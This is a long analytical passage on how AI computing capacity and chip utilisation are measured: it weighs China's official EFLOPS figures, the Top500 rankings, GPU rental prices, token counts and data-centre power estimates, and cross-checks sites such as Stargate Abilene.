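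President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. Outsiders would not have seen the confidential reports, but American officials lost what would have been their most direct source on the size and location of the country's largest clusters.

### China's official series

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power", its term for AI capacity, and does so quickly. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that a vice-minister announced the end-of-March figure on 21 April. By contrast, the EU study of 2023 data appeared in July 2025.

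| Date | Official AI capacity | Number format |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 EFLOPS | Not stated, almost certainly 32-bit |
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | 16-bit |
| March 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS | Not stated, probably 16-bit |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | Not stated, probably 16-bit |

The first figure is from China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025). The second is from Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025), which labels it FP16, meaning 16-bit. The change of format accounts for most of the apparent rise in China's AI capacity between the two figures, which is almost ninefold in six months.

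#### The older format

MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set the targets that the older figures belong to, including 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025. It does not state the number format, but Hanso gives it as 32-bit.

A comparison in the plan's glossary supports this. The ministry equates 1 EFLOPS with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, or 200 PFLOPS each. The Top500 list gives Tianhe-2A a peak of about 100 PFLOPS at 64 bits. Its processors work twice as fast on 32-bit numbers, so its 32-bit peak would be about 200 PFLOPS, which matches the glossary.

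No single factor converts the old figures into the new ones, because the ratio depends on the chips. An H100 is about 15 times as fast at dense 16-bit work as at ordinary 32-bit work, while some other processors are only twice as fast. Forecasts by the market research firm IDC give a rough idea of the real growth. Tao quotes IDC's projections of 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 and 2,782 for 2028, and a report by IDC and the server maker Inspur projected growth of 46% a year from 2023 to 2028. Working backwards from 2028 at that rate gives about 420 EFLOPS in 2023. Assuming constant growth between then and the end of 2025, capacity was about 660 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. If IDC and the ministry count similar things, China's AI capacity grew by around 20% in the first half of 2025, rather than 776%.

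#### Converting 2,185 EFLOPS

The size of the June 2026 total depends almost entirely on the format:

number of H100s = 2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ operations per second of one H100

| If the total means | Speed of one H100 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit, or 16-bit with sparsity | 1,979 trillion | 1.1 million |
| Dense 16-bit | 989.5 trillion | 2.2 million |
| Ordinary 32-bit | 67 trillion | 32.6 million |

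The 32-bit reading cannot be right because it would give China more AI capacity than the about 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimated for the entire world at the end of 2025. The dense 16-bit reading is the most likely because Tao states the 2025 figure in 16-bit numbers, and the result is of the same order of magnitude as independent estimates for China. This reading also needs no further conversion to H100e for chips that, like the H100, double their speed at 8 bits.

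But the true total could still be half the announced figure if local officials copied advertised speeds that include sparsity. A ministry that adds up returns from thousands of data centres would have to check each chip's specifications to avoid this, and the announcements don't show that it does.

Between June 2025 and March 2026, the official figure rose by 1,094 EFLOPS, or about 1.1 million H100s at 16 bits. That is twice Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production for all of 2025. Imported chips and other Chinese designers could account for much of the difference. The ministry may also have begun to count data centres that it had missed before, in which case part of the real growth happened earlier. By June 2026, the official total was 79% of what IDC had forecast for 2028.

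China's National Data Administration, a separate agency, publishes the Digital China Development Index. China Daily reported that the index reached 150.51 in 2024, up 10.65% from the year before. Its digital infrastructure component rose by 17.55%. The index combines many indicators and has no physical unit, so it can't be converted into a number of chips or used to check the ministry's total.

#### Targets and subsidies

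Chinese officials have reasons to report high numbers. The 2023 plan set annual targets and asked local governments to draw up their own plans. The 2024 targets were 260 EFLOPS in total and an AI share of 30%, or 78 EFLOPS, and the reported results were 280 EFLOPS and 90 EFLOPS. Officials who have promised growth have little reason to leave out old chips or half-finished centres. Tao adds that the central government has endorsed building moderately ahead of demand, and that local governments subsidise construction. A large total may therefore include many idle machines.

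Rules about domestic chips may have the opposite effect on part of the count. Some provinces reportedly pay up to half the electricity costs of large facilities that use Chinese chips, and newer guidelines require any data centre with government support to use only Chinese chips. An operator with Nvidia chips, particularly diverted ones, could lose money by listing them, so it might leave them out or describe them as Chinese. The official total could be too high for domestic chips and too low for foreign ones, and the errors would not necessarily cancel out.

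### The Top500 and China's "dark" capacity

The Top500 is a ranking of supercomputers that has appeared twice a year since 1993. Its organisers rank machines by their speed in solving a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. For n equations,

speed ≈ ⅔n³ ÷ time taken

*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes such a run on a new machine in Shenzhen. Jack Dongarra is a Turing Award winner and a co-founder of the list. The engineers solved 37,647,359 equations at 2.198 EFLOPS. This takes about 3.6 × 10²² operations, so the run must have lasted about four and a half hours. The machine drew 40–42 MW during the run.

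A benchmark result is better evidence than an advertised speed, because the machine has to do the work and the test program checks the answer. But commercial operators have good reason not to run the test. If 100,000 GPUs rent for $2–3 an hour each, taking them away from customers for four and a half hours costs $0.9–1.35 million, plus the engineers' time. The result would also show rivals how large the operator's cluster is. Public laboratories have more to gain, since a high rank helps to justify their budgets.

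The 64-bit test also suits scientific machines better than AI clusters. Nvidia's GB300 has only a few per cent of the GB200's 64-bit performance, although it is at least as fast for AI. A company that replaced its GB200s with GB300s could increase its AI capacity and still fall down the list. The list includes some cloud clusters, such as Microsoft's Eagle, but most of the largest AI clusters are missing.

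#### China's withdrawal and partial return

In 2019, nearly half the machines on the list were Chinese. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a reprint from the *South China Morning Post*, reports what Dongarra told the *Post* in 2023: Chinese institutions had once taken part enthusiastically, but stopped submitting their most advanced machines as political tensions and American export controls increased. On the November 2025 list, China's fastest machine was below 0.1 EFLOPS, while El Capitan in California led with about 1.8.

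A system at the top of the Top500 list could draw the attention of the officials who decide which Chinese organisations may buy American technology. That risk is smaller for a machine with Chinese processors, such as LineShine, whose engineers intended its result for the list. The result is 22% above El Capitan's. Even so, the disclosure was selective. Dongarra describes the network, memory and software in detail but notes that the processor's exact model, manufacturer and production process are not stated. Those details would help outsiders judge how many more such machines China could build.

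LineShine can run AI programs because its central processors contain circuits for the matrix calculations used in AI. But it has no GPUs or other separate accelerators, so its appearance in public rankings reveals almost nothing about Huawei's Ascend chips or imported Nvidia chips.

#### The 6,000-fold gap

The Star compared the ministry's figure of 1,882 EFLOPS with the combined speed of China's machines on the Top500. Its ratio of about 6,000 implies that those machines totalled only 0.31 EFLOPS. According to the article, some experts took the difference as a sign of a "dark pool" of hidden computing power.

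The article warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. One is probably a 16-bit peak and the other a measured 64-bit speed. Even a single machine's peak varies widely with the number format. LineShine's is 2.7 EFLOPS at 64 bits, 5.4 at 32 bits, 11 at 16 bits and about 40 with 8-bit integers.

The Star puts China's total at 120–230 EFLOPS after conversion to the Top500's standard, which reduces the gap to a factor of 380–730. This total is still too high, because many AI chips sold in China can do little or no 64-bit work. Adding LineShine's result, which comes from one test on one scientific computer, would raise the Chinese machines' total to 2.5 EFLOPS and reduce the gap to a factor of about 50–90, without any change in the number of AI chips in China.

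The rest of the gap mostly reflects who submits results. The same comparison would show a dark pool in the United States, where Colossus 2, a publicly known site, has 1.11 million H100e. At 16 bits, that is about 1,100 EFLOPS, or 600 times El Capitan's measured speed. The Top500 is reliable for the machines it lists, but it does not measure total computing power.

### Penalties and audits

Whether companies answer a survey depends largely on what happens if they don't. Green Web Foundation's *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* notes that its author knew of no consequences for operators who had ignored the European reporting rules. Germany, which had the best response rate in the first round, has its own energy efficiency law with a lower threshold of 300 kW and collects the reports itself, which may explain part of its lead. In Texas, nearly everyone answered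 because they risked losing a grid connection.

The threat of a penalty can make operators respond, but it does not ensure that their answers are accurate. The operator of a shared data centre knows how much power it supplies but may not know what its tenants have installed. The European study found that contracts and confidentiality clauses can also prevent such operators from passing on tenants' data. Fining the operator would do little to fix this. A law meant to count AI chips would have to require their owners to report them, and auditors would need purchase records or access to the racks to check those reports.

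Checks can also change what people report. China's 2023 plan called for closer monitoring of how full data centres are, and for extra scrutiny of new projects in areas where overall occupancy is below 50%. An official who wants another data centre in an area at 45% therefore has a reason to overstate occupancy.

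## Evidence of how much the chips are used

Chinese officials monitor rack occupancy, which is only one kind of utilisation. Cloud companies can also quote the share of capacity that customers have booked, including capacity under contracts that have not yet started.

An invented example shows how much measures of the same machines can differ. A cloud company has a hall with room for 12,500 H100s and has installed 10,000. Customers have signed contracts for 9,000, but contracts for 500 of those don't start until next month. On average, 7,500 GPUs are running a job. A busy GPU draws 80% of its rated power and reaches 40% of its peak speed, while an idle one draws 20%of its rated power.

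| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racks occupied | 10,000 ÷ 12,500 | 80% |
| Capacity booked | 9,000 ÷ 10,000 | 90% |
| Hours rented | 8,500 ÷ 10,000 | 85% |
| Power drawn | (7,500 × 0.8 + 2,500 × 0.2) ÷ 10,000 | 65% |
| Share of peak calculations | 7,500 × 0.4 ÷ 10,000 | 30% |

The company could truthfully tell investors that its cluster is 90% utilised. The power figure also depends on what it is measured against, since the same draw is 65% of the maximum for the installed servers but only 52% of the maximum for a full hall.

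A chip that is busy all day can still run at less than 40% of its peak speed. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens per second per GPU when each user receives 50 tokens per second. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, with two operations per parameter, so the GPU performs roughly 73 trillion operations per second, or 4% of its peak. At the highest speed in the test, 2,965 tokens per second, it reaches 11% of its peak. These estimates leave out some of the work of reading long texts, but most of the chip's peak speed still goes unused.

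### Rental prices

Rental prices for the H100 are the most widely published evidence of demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, in which the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most rentals are on contracts of six months or more, and the parties rarely publish the price.

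Posted prices are easier to collect but respond slowly to changes in use. A cloud company that rents GPUs on demand usually keeps its price fixed as the number of customers varies. It changes the price only after it has had too many idle machines, or none, for a while. Its utilisation therefore changes before its price does, but outsiders see only the price.

In early 2026, measures of the H100's price moved in different directions. The midpoint of the one-year contract range rose 32% between January and March. Over the same months, the broader index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* slipped from $2.82 to $2.80, probably because it gives extra weight to the largest clouds and filters out sudden jumps. A third series, from the start-up Ornn, fell to about 23% below its January level during the first quarter, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты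 Nvidia* (2026). Anyone who followed only Ornn's prices would have thought demand was weakening, even though SemiAnalysis was marking on-demand H100s as sold out at the time.

Since the spring, the measures have mostly risen. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that in the year to late October, rents rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Ornn figures published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The B200's rental price was $9.52 an hour on 28 November, up 4.7% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Prices for the H100 and H200 had also risen.

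The level of rental prices is harder to establish than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Amazon's on-demand price was $6.88, according to IntuitionLabs. An estimate that divides a cloud company's revenue by a single H100 price could therefore be wrong by a factor of 2.5.

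#### What a change in price can mean

Rents fall when chips are idle and their owners compete for customers, but they can also fall while every chip is busy. A GB200 has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, so if a GB200 rents for $4 an hour, a customer whose work runs equally well on either chip will pay at most $1.60 an hour for an H100. Rents also fall when supply grows so quickly that owners have to attract customers who would not have paid the old price.

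Growing supply probably explains much of the long fall in H100 prices. SemiAnalysis's composite index dropped from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.81 in December 2025, while sales of AI chips grew rapidly. If idle H100s had caused the fall, customers could have demanded large discounts when their contracts ended. But CoreWeave said its H100 customers were renewing at only 5% below the original price, according to a16z's *Charts of the Week*.

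Comparing chips of different ages can help separate these causes. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group of chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. A general lack of demand would have lowered all three medians. However, each median covers whatever chips were on offer that month, so part of the rise for the newest group reflects the arrival of more expensive models.

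Rents can rise without chips being used more. SemiAnalysis reports that memory prices rose sharply in early 2026 and that server makers raised prices by even more. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new clusters, which reduced supply. Chips with more memory also became more valuable as models handled longer texts. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, but in China it rents for about half the price of an H100 because it has plenty of fast memory. Rents therefore follow what customers can do with a chip more closely than its rating in H100e.

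Several publishers of price data have a financial interest in the market. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals itself and sells the full version of its data. Ornn brokers GPU capacity, and a16z's crypto fund led its first funding round, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. When a16z cites Ornn's prices as a sign of strong demand, it is using data from a company it has invested in. More independent figures may come from S&P Global Energy, which has announced daily price assessments for four Nvidia GPUs. Exchanges also plan to offer futures on GPU rents, but regulators had not approved them when Newcomer's article appeared. Futures would bring more scrutiny to the indices but also give traders a reason to manipulate them.

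### Claims of scarcity

In November 2025 Jensen Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out", and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that six-year-old A100s were still running at "full utilization" (Blockworks' *Friday charts* quotes both). But SemiAnalysis still listed on-demand H100s at $2.20–3.00 that month and did not mark them as sold out until February. Huang may have meant newer chips or the largest clouds. Kress did not say what she meant by utilisation, and the A100s could all be under contract without being busy.

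Nvidia has an interest in saying that its chips are scarce and that they stay useful for six years. Customers order earlier if they fear a shortage, and they can justify a higher price if the chips last. Cloud companies also benefit from a shortage. SemiAnalysis reports that they can now ask for larger prepayments and longer contracts, and can choose when contracts start. Their claims of a shortage are more credible when they turn business away. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked were sold out.

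But a shortage can leave chips idle. SemiAnalysis found that customers with on-demand GPUs were unwilling to give them up, presumably because they might not get them back. Some customers sublet part of their clusters instead. A GPU that a customer keeps just in case counts as booked and rented, though it may do no work. Chips that a cloud company lacks the power to plug in, like those Satya Nadella described, are also idle and add to the shortage.

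Even a well-known operator can have spare capacity in a tight market. *The Warring States Period*, a forum post about AI companies, says that SpaceX rented spare capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet because its older Grok models were no longer competitive. The deals covered about 330,000 GPUs. SpaceX may have been using these GPUs before, but it evidently valued that use less than the rent.

Where a company discloses enough about its rental business, outsiders can estimate how many hours it sells:

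share of hours rented = rental revenue ÷ (GPUs × hours in the period × price per GPU-hour)

The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *The GPU Revenue Ladder*, calculates from SpaceX's listing documents that its contract price was $5.27 per GPU-hour but that it earned only $2.44 per GPU-hour in the third quarter. If unrented hours explained the whole gap, customers would have rented 46% of the available hours. That estimate is unreliable because contracts that began partway through the quarter, introductory discounts, or GPUs that SpaceX kept for its own models would also lower revenue per GPU-hour.

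### Power and heat

Average power draw, which Epoch AI puts at 60–80% of capacity, is more directly related to use than price is. Epoch AI attributes the unused part to idle time and maintenance. With the invented cluster's power figures, a draw of 60% would mean that two-thirds of the GPUs were busy, and a draw of 80% would mean that all of them were. If busy GPUs drew their full rated power instead of 80% of it, the same readings would mean that only 50–75% were busy. The range describes large AI data centres in general, so it cannot show whether a particular site is busy.

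Heat and vapour in images are much cruder evidence of how much the chips are used. If the hypothetical cluster had no customers but its servers stayed on, the hall would still give off a fifth of its maximum heat, which might be enough to keep some of the fans running.

### Token volumes

Companies sometimes publish the number of tokens their models process, but this is an unreliable measure of how much work their chips do. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* reports that Google's monthly total rose 330-fold, from 9.7 trillion in May 2024 to 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Google's computing capacity cannot have grown nearly that much. The number of tokens a chip can process has risen quickly, and the total includes free services such as AI summaries in search, which may use small models.

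Software alone can multiply the number of tokens a chip produces per second. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* shows the same Nvidia B300 producing about 1,000 tokens per second without three software improvements and about 14,000 with them. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports an increase from 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per GPU between April and June 2026. With that improvement, a company could have doubled its traffic over those two months with fewer than half as many busy GPUs.

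The mix of tokens matters even more. AI agents send the whole conversation back to the model at each step, and the model can reuse cached results for the text it has already read. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes a consultancy whose agents read 388.5 billion tokens in 27 days, 374.2 billion of them from the cache. The agents wrote 393 million tokens, about one for every thousand they read.

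A recent disclosure by DeepSeek shows that raw token counts can be misleading. 刘 (2026), in *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本*, reports that one of the company's clusters processes 155 trillion tokens a day and earns $38 per GPU-hour at off-peak prices. The cluster's daily token count is about 50% higher than Google's daily average across all its services in May. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese demand, discussed below, uses a rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour for business customers. At that rate, the cluster would need 8 million H100e, several times what China is thought to have.

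DeepSeek's prices suggest a much smaller cluster. Off-peak, it charges $0.003 per million cached tokens, $0.15 per million new input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that the cache supplied 97.2% of the input during a busy period in December 2026. If one token in a thousand is output, as at the consultancy, then

average price = 0.971 × $0.003 + 0.028 × $0.15 + 0.001 × $0.60 = $0.0077 per million tokens

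The cluster processes 6.5 trillion tokens an hour, which would cost customers about $50,000. At $38 per GPU per hour, that implies roughly 1,300 GPUs. If 1% of the tokens were output, the estimate would be about 2,200. The mix of input and output tokens is uncertain, but the cluster probably has a few thousand GPUs at most.

The $38 is also theoretical billing rather than actual income, according to 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*, which notes that DeepSeek did not fully disclose the cluster's hardware or how much of its traffic customers pay for. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils open-source tool to cut AI operating costs for businesses*, adds that nobody had independently tested the software's efficiency. The type of chip matters as well. In DeepSeek's December figures, a Huawei Ascend 950DT earned 118 yuan an hour, while an unnamed competitor running the same model, widely believed to be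 Nvidia's B200 or GB200, earned 318. The same traffic would therefore occupy about 2.7 times as many Ascend chips.

Public token rankings cover only a small part of the market. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, counted 252 trillion tokens in the last full week of November. That is less than DeepSeek's one cluster would process in two days. Chinese models accounted for two-thirds of OpenRouter's total, but companies outside China can also run these models, so that share does not measure how much chips in China are used.

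### ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate

ChinaTalk starts from the work that China's AI systems do and calculates how many chips the country must have. It first estimates how much computing power each kind of inference (running finished models) needs on average. The largest category is business customers who connect their software to a model. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organisations had each used more than a trillion tokens in a year, and about 9,000 more than 10 billion. Counting each at the minimum,

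(200 × 1 trillion + 9,000 × 10 billion) ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ 0.8 million = 41,000 H100e

ChinaTalk adds guesses for other American companies and assumes that Chinese demand is about 40% of the American total, which gives 50,000 H100e. It allows 30,000 for recommendation systems and 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses, and is least confident in the 45,000 figure. With chatbots, video generation and other uses, the total is 237,000 H100e running continuously.

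The remaining steps turn this into a stock of chips:

1. Chips for inference are busy 55% of the time, so China needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e.
2. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. ChinaTalk scales this up from DeepSeek's published figure for one model, which it raises by half because it suspects under-reporting.
3. Training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours, so training needs 298 million ÷ 2,336 = 128,000 H100e.
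4. Together, these make a minimum of about 558,000 H100e.
5. Only 20% of the whole fleet is operating at any moment, so the total is 558,000 ÷ 0.2 = 2.8 million H100e.

The last step multiplies everything before it by five, and the 20% comes from conversations and other people's estimates, not from a measurement.

| Assumed utilisation of the whole fleet | China's total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million H100e |
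| 20% | 2.8 million H100e |
| 30% | 1.9 million H100e |
| 40% | 1.4 million H100e |

ChinaTalk considers 10–30% plausible and warns about how sensitive the result is. A slightly different guess would have removed the close match with its supply-side estimate, so the match is only weak support.

The calculation also appears to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. On average, inference occupies 237,000 H100e and training 34,000 (298 million hours spread over the year). Together they occupy 271,000, about 10% of 2.8 million. If 20% of the fleet were working at any moment, the fleet would total about 1.4 million H100e.

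The inference figures are also uncertain. ChinaTalk's rate for business customers is 0.8 million tokens an hour per chip, or 222 a second. This is less than a quarter of the 982 a second that SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek R1 on an H200, which suggests that ChinaTalk overestimates the chips these customers need. But a large closed model could be slower than DeepSeek R1, and real traffic is less steady than a benchmark. ChinaTalk also estimates that 300 million casual users, each using 1,000 tokens a day, would need about 1,000 H100e. At the rate for business customers, they would need nearly 16,000. ChinaTalk may have assumed smaller models for casual users, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on the chosen rate.

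### Idle data centres in China

Early in 2025, while Chinese companies were complaining of a chip shortage, ChinaTalk summarised two Chinese magazine articles about idle computing centres. One, by TMTPost, estimated that AI computing centres had provided 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of 2024 and that customers had used 560 million, or about a third. That equals roughly 390,000 chips, of which 128,000 were in use on average. The estimate probably leaves out many chips at large technology companies, since the other magazine, Caijing, estimated that China had added a million AI chips in 2024 alone.

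TMTPost also reported that fewer than 60% of racks were in use across the industry, and gave typical utilisation rates of 40–60% for public clouds, 25–40% for government clouds and no more than 5% for private systems. These rates support a proposal by Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud that more computing go through cloud services. Both companies would profit from that, so the 5% figure deserves some caution.

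Chips could sit idle during a shortage because many were in the wrong places or had the wrong owners. Local governments and speculators had bought GPUs but lacked the skill to connect them or keep them running. An Lin of Alibaba Cloud described "fake" clusters of 10,000 GPUs, which were scattered over several data centres, and "pseudo" clusters, which were in one place but could not train one large model together. Neither kind was much use to a developer who needed 10,000 GPUs for a single training run. Customers of centres with Huawei chips also had to adapt their software.

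Demand for training had also fallen. Dozens of Chinese companies were training their own models in 2023, but TMTPost reported that only about 10% of the 188 approved models were still in training by late 2024, though ChinaTalk notes that this figure has no source. Demand for inference was growing fast but had not yet made up for the drop. Technical experts at Chinese companies expected the surplus to last until mid-2025.

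The government responded by restricting new construction and encouraging cloud companies to rent idle chips from local centres. Overcapacity remained an official concern in 2025, when the industry ministry invited companies to develop better technology for managing and sharing computing power. A translator's note in CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* lists reducing overcapacity among the aims behind the ministry's slogan.

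By October 2026, H100s were in demand in China. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a company in eastern China had raised its asking price for a server of eight H100s to 84,000 yuan a month, or 14.58 yuan (about $2.10) per GPU-hour. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports that a buyer in Beijing had offered 88,000 yuan, slightly above the top of the published range. Neither was a completed deal, but a buyer would be unlikely to offer that much if H100s were sitting unused across the country.

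The market for older Huawei chips may be very different from the market for H100s. DeepSeek's December software release makes it easier to run one model on the new Ascend 950DT, but does little for a remote data centre full of 910Bs from 2023. Many chips of other kinds could be idle even when the average price of H100s is high.

Local governments can make their centres look busy to Beijing without falsifying anything, because a rack full of idle servers counts as occupied. A figure such as the 76% reported for the area around Horinger could be accurate even if customers used only a third of the chip-hours. Some governments now ask for more than occupancy. A tender in Dezhou, in Shandong province, required the contractor to run the centre for at least five years and earn a minimum revenue from computing each year. Revenue is a better test than occupancy because someone has to pay for the computing,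 although a state-owned customer could still buy hours it does not need.

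## Where independent estimates agree and where they conflict

Analysts often check one kind of evidence against another, but a match between two figures is reassuring only if they could have differed.

### One campus: Stargate Abilene

Few large AI data centres have as much public documentation as Stargate Abilene in Texas. Crusoe developed its eight buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW of total facility power per building after comparing six estimates. The table shows what some of the published figures imply, using a PUE of 1.4 to convert IT power to total facility power.

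| Evidence | Facility power per building | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 103 MW of IT power per building | 144 MW | Crusoe |
| 618 MW for six buildings | 144 MW | Oracle, probably from the same design |
| 50,000 GB200 GPUs at 2,093 W each | 147 MW | Crusoe for the number, mostly Nvidia for the power |
| 1.2 GW for eight buildings | 150 MW | Press reports, probably from Crusoe |
| Substations of 200 MW and 1 GW | 150 MW | Construction records and images |

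The first four rows probably all derive from Crusoe's design, so they shouldn't be counted as four independent confirmations. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered 618 MW, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* points out that this is exactly six times Crusoe's 103 MW. A metered figure is unlikely to be such an exact multiple, so Oracle was probably quoting the design. Crusoe also disclosed the 50,000 GPUs per building, according to Epoch AI, and R&D World gives the matching totals of 400,000 GPUs and 1.2 GW. The GPU calculation still shows that Crusoe's chip count and power figure are consistent with each other.

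The equipment outside the buildings is better evidence because Epoch AI can count the chillers, each with 24 fans, and estimate their capacity without relying on Crusoe's statements. Crusoe would also have little reason to buy chillers and substations it didn't need. But engineers chose this equipment to suit the planned load, so it shows that Crusoe built roughly what it had designed, not how much power the chips draw. The six estimates therefore come from perhaps two independent sources, the design and the visible equipment.

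These sources were much less help with timing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* at first put the site's operating capacity at 0.6 GW, or four buildings. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in an image from 24 March 2026, and the due date given for Building 4 in a regulatory filing had passed. On 22 April, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the institute went back to an estimate of two buildings, or about 300 MW of facility power. The image and the filing agreed, but they were evidence of construction and could not show whether Oracle had the chips running.

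Epoch AI now estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 started in late May and the last two on 1 November. It extrapolated the November date from the pace of earlier buildings. A year earlier, it had forecast that the site would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. On the current timeline, the site passed 1 GW about four months later than forecast, although the estimate of its size had hardly changed.

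### The first gigawatt campus

Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compares two rankings of the largest campuses. SemiAnalysis ranked two groups of Google campuses highest, one around Omaha and one around Columbus, Ohio, and estimated that the Columbus group had passed 1 GW. Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana to be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

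Most of this disagreement comes from definitions. SemiAnalysis counts several campuses as one if fast links let them train a model together, and its Google totals include ordinary cloud servers. Only about 500 MW of the gigawatt around Columbus was for AI. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* describes Google's cluster there as four campuses in three counties. Epoch AI generally treats buildings as one site only if they are less than 10 km apart and share a chip owner or operator, and it lists Google's sites in Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster separately.

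The two rankings are closer when they use the same definition. In Epoch AI's data, the three Ohio sites together had about 437,000 H100e in February 2026, slightly less than New Carlisle's 471,000. The power figures are also higher for New Carlisle, which had 626 MW of IT power at the time according to Epoch AI, compared with SemiAnalysis's figure of 500 MW for AI around Columbus. New Carlisle could therefore have been the larger AI site even if SemiAnalysis was right about Google's total.

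A headline can also make estimates seem to conflict when the data agree. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World", referring to what xAI was still building. Ontiveros and colleagues had counted enough chillers there to cool only about 200 MW, and Epoch AI's own count that September gave the same figure.

Estimates can also differ because some count IT power and others count facility power. By Epoch AI's estimates, New Carlisle had 910 MW of IT power in March 2026, or about 1.1 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2, and reached 1 GW of IT power in October. An article about the first gigawatt site could therefore correctly give either date.

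Both dates are uncertain. New Carlisle has no outside cooling equipment to count, so Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates most of its buildings from the progress of their roofs and generators. For the last two buildings, Epoch AI assumed that operation starts five months after the roof is complete, then added four months because some equipment was still missing.

Colossus 2 may have reached 1 GW of IT power before New Carlisle. In late November 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 946 MW to 1,246 MW, which moved it ahead of New Carlisle. The new estimate is close to the roughly 1,200 MW implied by Musk's claim in late September that 550,000 GPUs were running. If he was right, Colossus 2 passed 1 GW about a month before New Carlisle. But the new estimate supports his claim only if Epoch AI based it on new images or other outside evidence rather than on the company's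 statements.

### The world: how much the known sites cover

For the world as a whole, Epoch AI compares the computing capacity at known sites with the capacity of all the chips that makers have sold:

coverage = H100e at known sites ÷ total H100e sold up to one quarter earlier

In November 2025 Epoch AI's directory listed 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million H100e. This was about 15% of the roughly 15 million that chip makers had delivered. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* compared 5.2 million H100e in the directory with 20.2 million delivered in June 2026, which gives 26% coverage. By September the directory had 86 sites, and Epoch AI put coverage at 44%. The estimate for early November was 45%. Much of the increase came from adding sites that were already operating.

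#### The lag between sale and use

When sales are growing quickly, the lag in this formula has a large effect on estimated coverage. At the growth rate in Epoch AI's sales data, makers would have sold about 32.4 million H100e by early August 2026 and 39.9 million by early November. With a one-quarter lag, 45% coverage in November implies that known sites hold 45% of the August total, or about 14.6 million H100e. The same sites would cover 37% of sales with no lag and 55% with a two-quarter lag.

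The right installation lag depends on the buyer. A company with an empty building and a grid connection can install chips within weeks, while one waiting for power may store them for months. The denominator also includes retired chips.

#### Why the interval is so wide

The 90% interval for coverage, 30% to 78%, is too wide to come from random errors at individual sites alone. The cooling model is usually off by no more than a factor of 1.4. If its errors were independent, they would largely cancel across 99 sites, and the total would be within about 6% of the truth four times out of five.

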